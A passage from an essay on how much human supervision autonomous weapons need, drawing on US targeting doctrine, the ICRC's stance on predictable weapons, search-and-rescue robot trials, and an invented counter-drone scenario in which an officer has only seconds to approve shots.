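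American policy is moving towards less direct supervision. The targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, because the doctrine describes possible future systems and the official was describing present ones, but the official gave no assurance about the future.

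Each phrase has a weakness when trustworthiness varies. If "control" means only that somebody approves each shot, the battery's crew had control when they relied on a wrong label and approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew. A requirement for "judgment" that can be fully met at launch doesn't oblige anyone to reassess when fog arrives an hour later.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, comes closer to addressing the practical problem. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. A commander can check predictability before launch by using test results to see whether she knows roughly what the weapon will do in each condition it may meet, and whether its permission ends in any other condition. An approval button does not make a weapon safe if it fails this check. If it passes, its actions are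 still partly governed by human decisions even when it loses its communications link.

### When intervention adds delay and error

Human supervision can also make matters worse. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites research showing that supervisors introduce errors and interruptions, and that switching between tasks increases errors and delays. It also describes real-world search-and-rescue trials in which Robinson and colleagues compared robots working with people to robots working alone. People helped when they redirected robots to cover the ground better or get through difficult terrain, but at other times their intervention was unnecessary or harmful.

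In the search for survivors, the human operators helped where they had a wider view of the task than the robots did. Combat is very different, but an officer on the loop also has the best reason to overrule the boat when the officer has the wider view.

Defence against drones leaves the least time. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, which sells counter-drone weapons, expects people to be in the loop at first, but eventually to start the process and then stay out of it. Hiatt has a commercial interest in customers accepting this, but he is right that a crew may have only seconds.

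As an invented example, suppose that eight aircraft approach a base together and stay within reach of its defences for 20 seconds. The supervising officer needs five seconds to check each one, so she can check only four. If every shot needs her approval, the defences can't fire at the other four, which is disastrous if they are all attack drones. If the software fires unless she vetoes the shot, it can engage all eight, but if one is a friendly helicopter, there is a 50 per cent chance that she won't check it in time to veto the shot.

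Neither rule is right for both situations. The officer can't choose between them during the 20 seconds, but she can an hour earlier, when she knows whether friendly aircraft will be flying. If the airspace is closed to them, she could authorise the software to fire at anything small and fast that approaches from one direction in the next ten minutes. If a helicopter is due, she could require approval for every shot and accept that some drones may get through, or ask the helicopter crew to wait.
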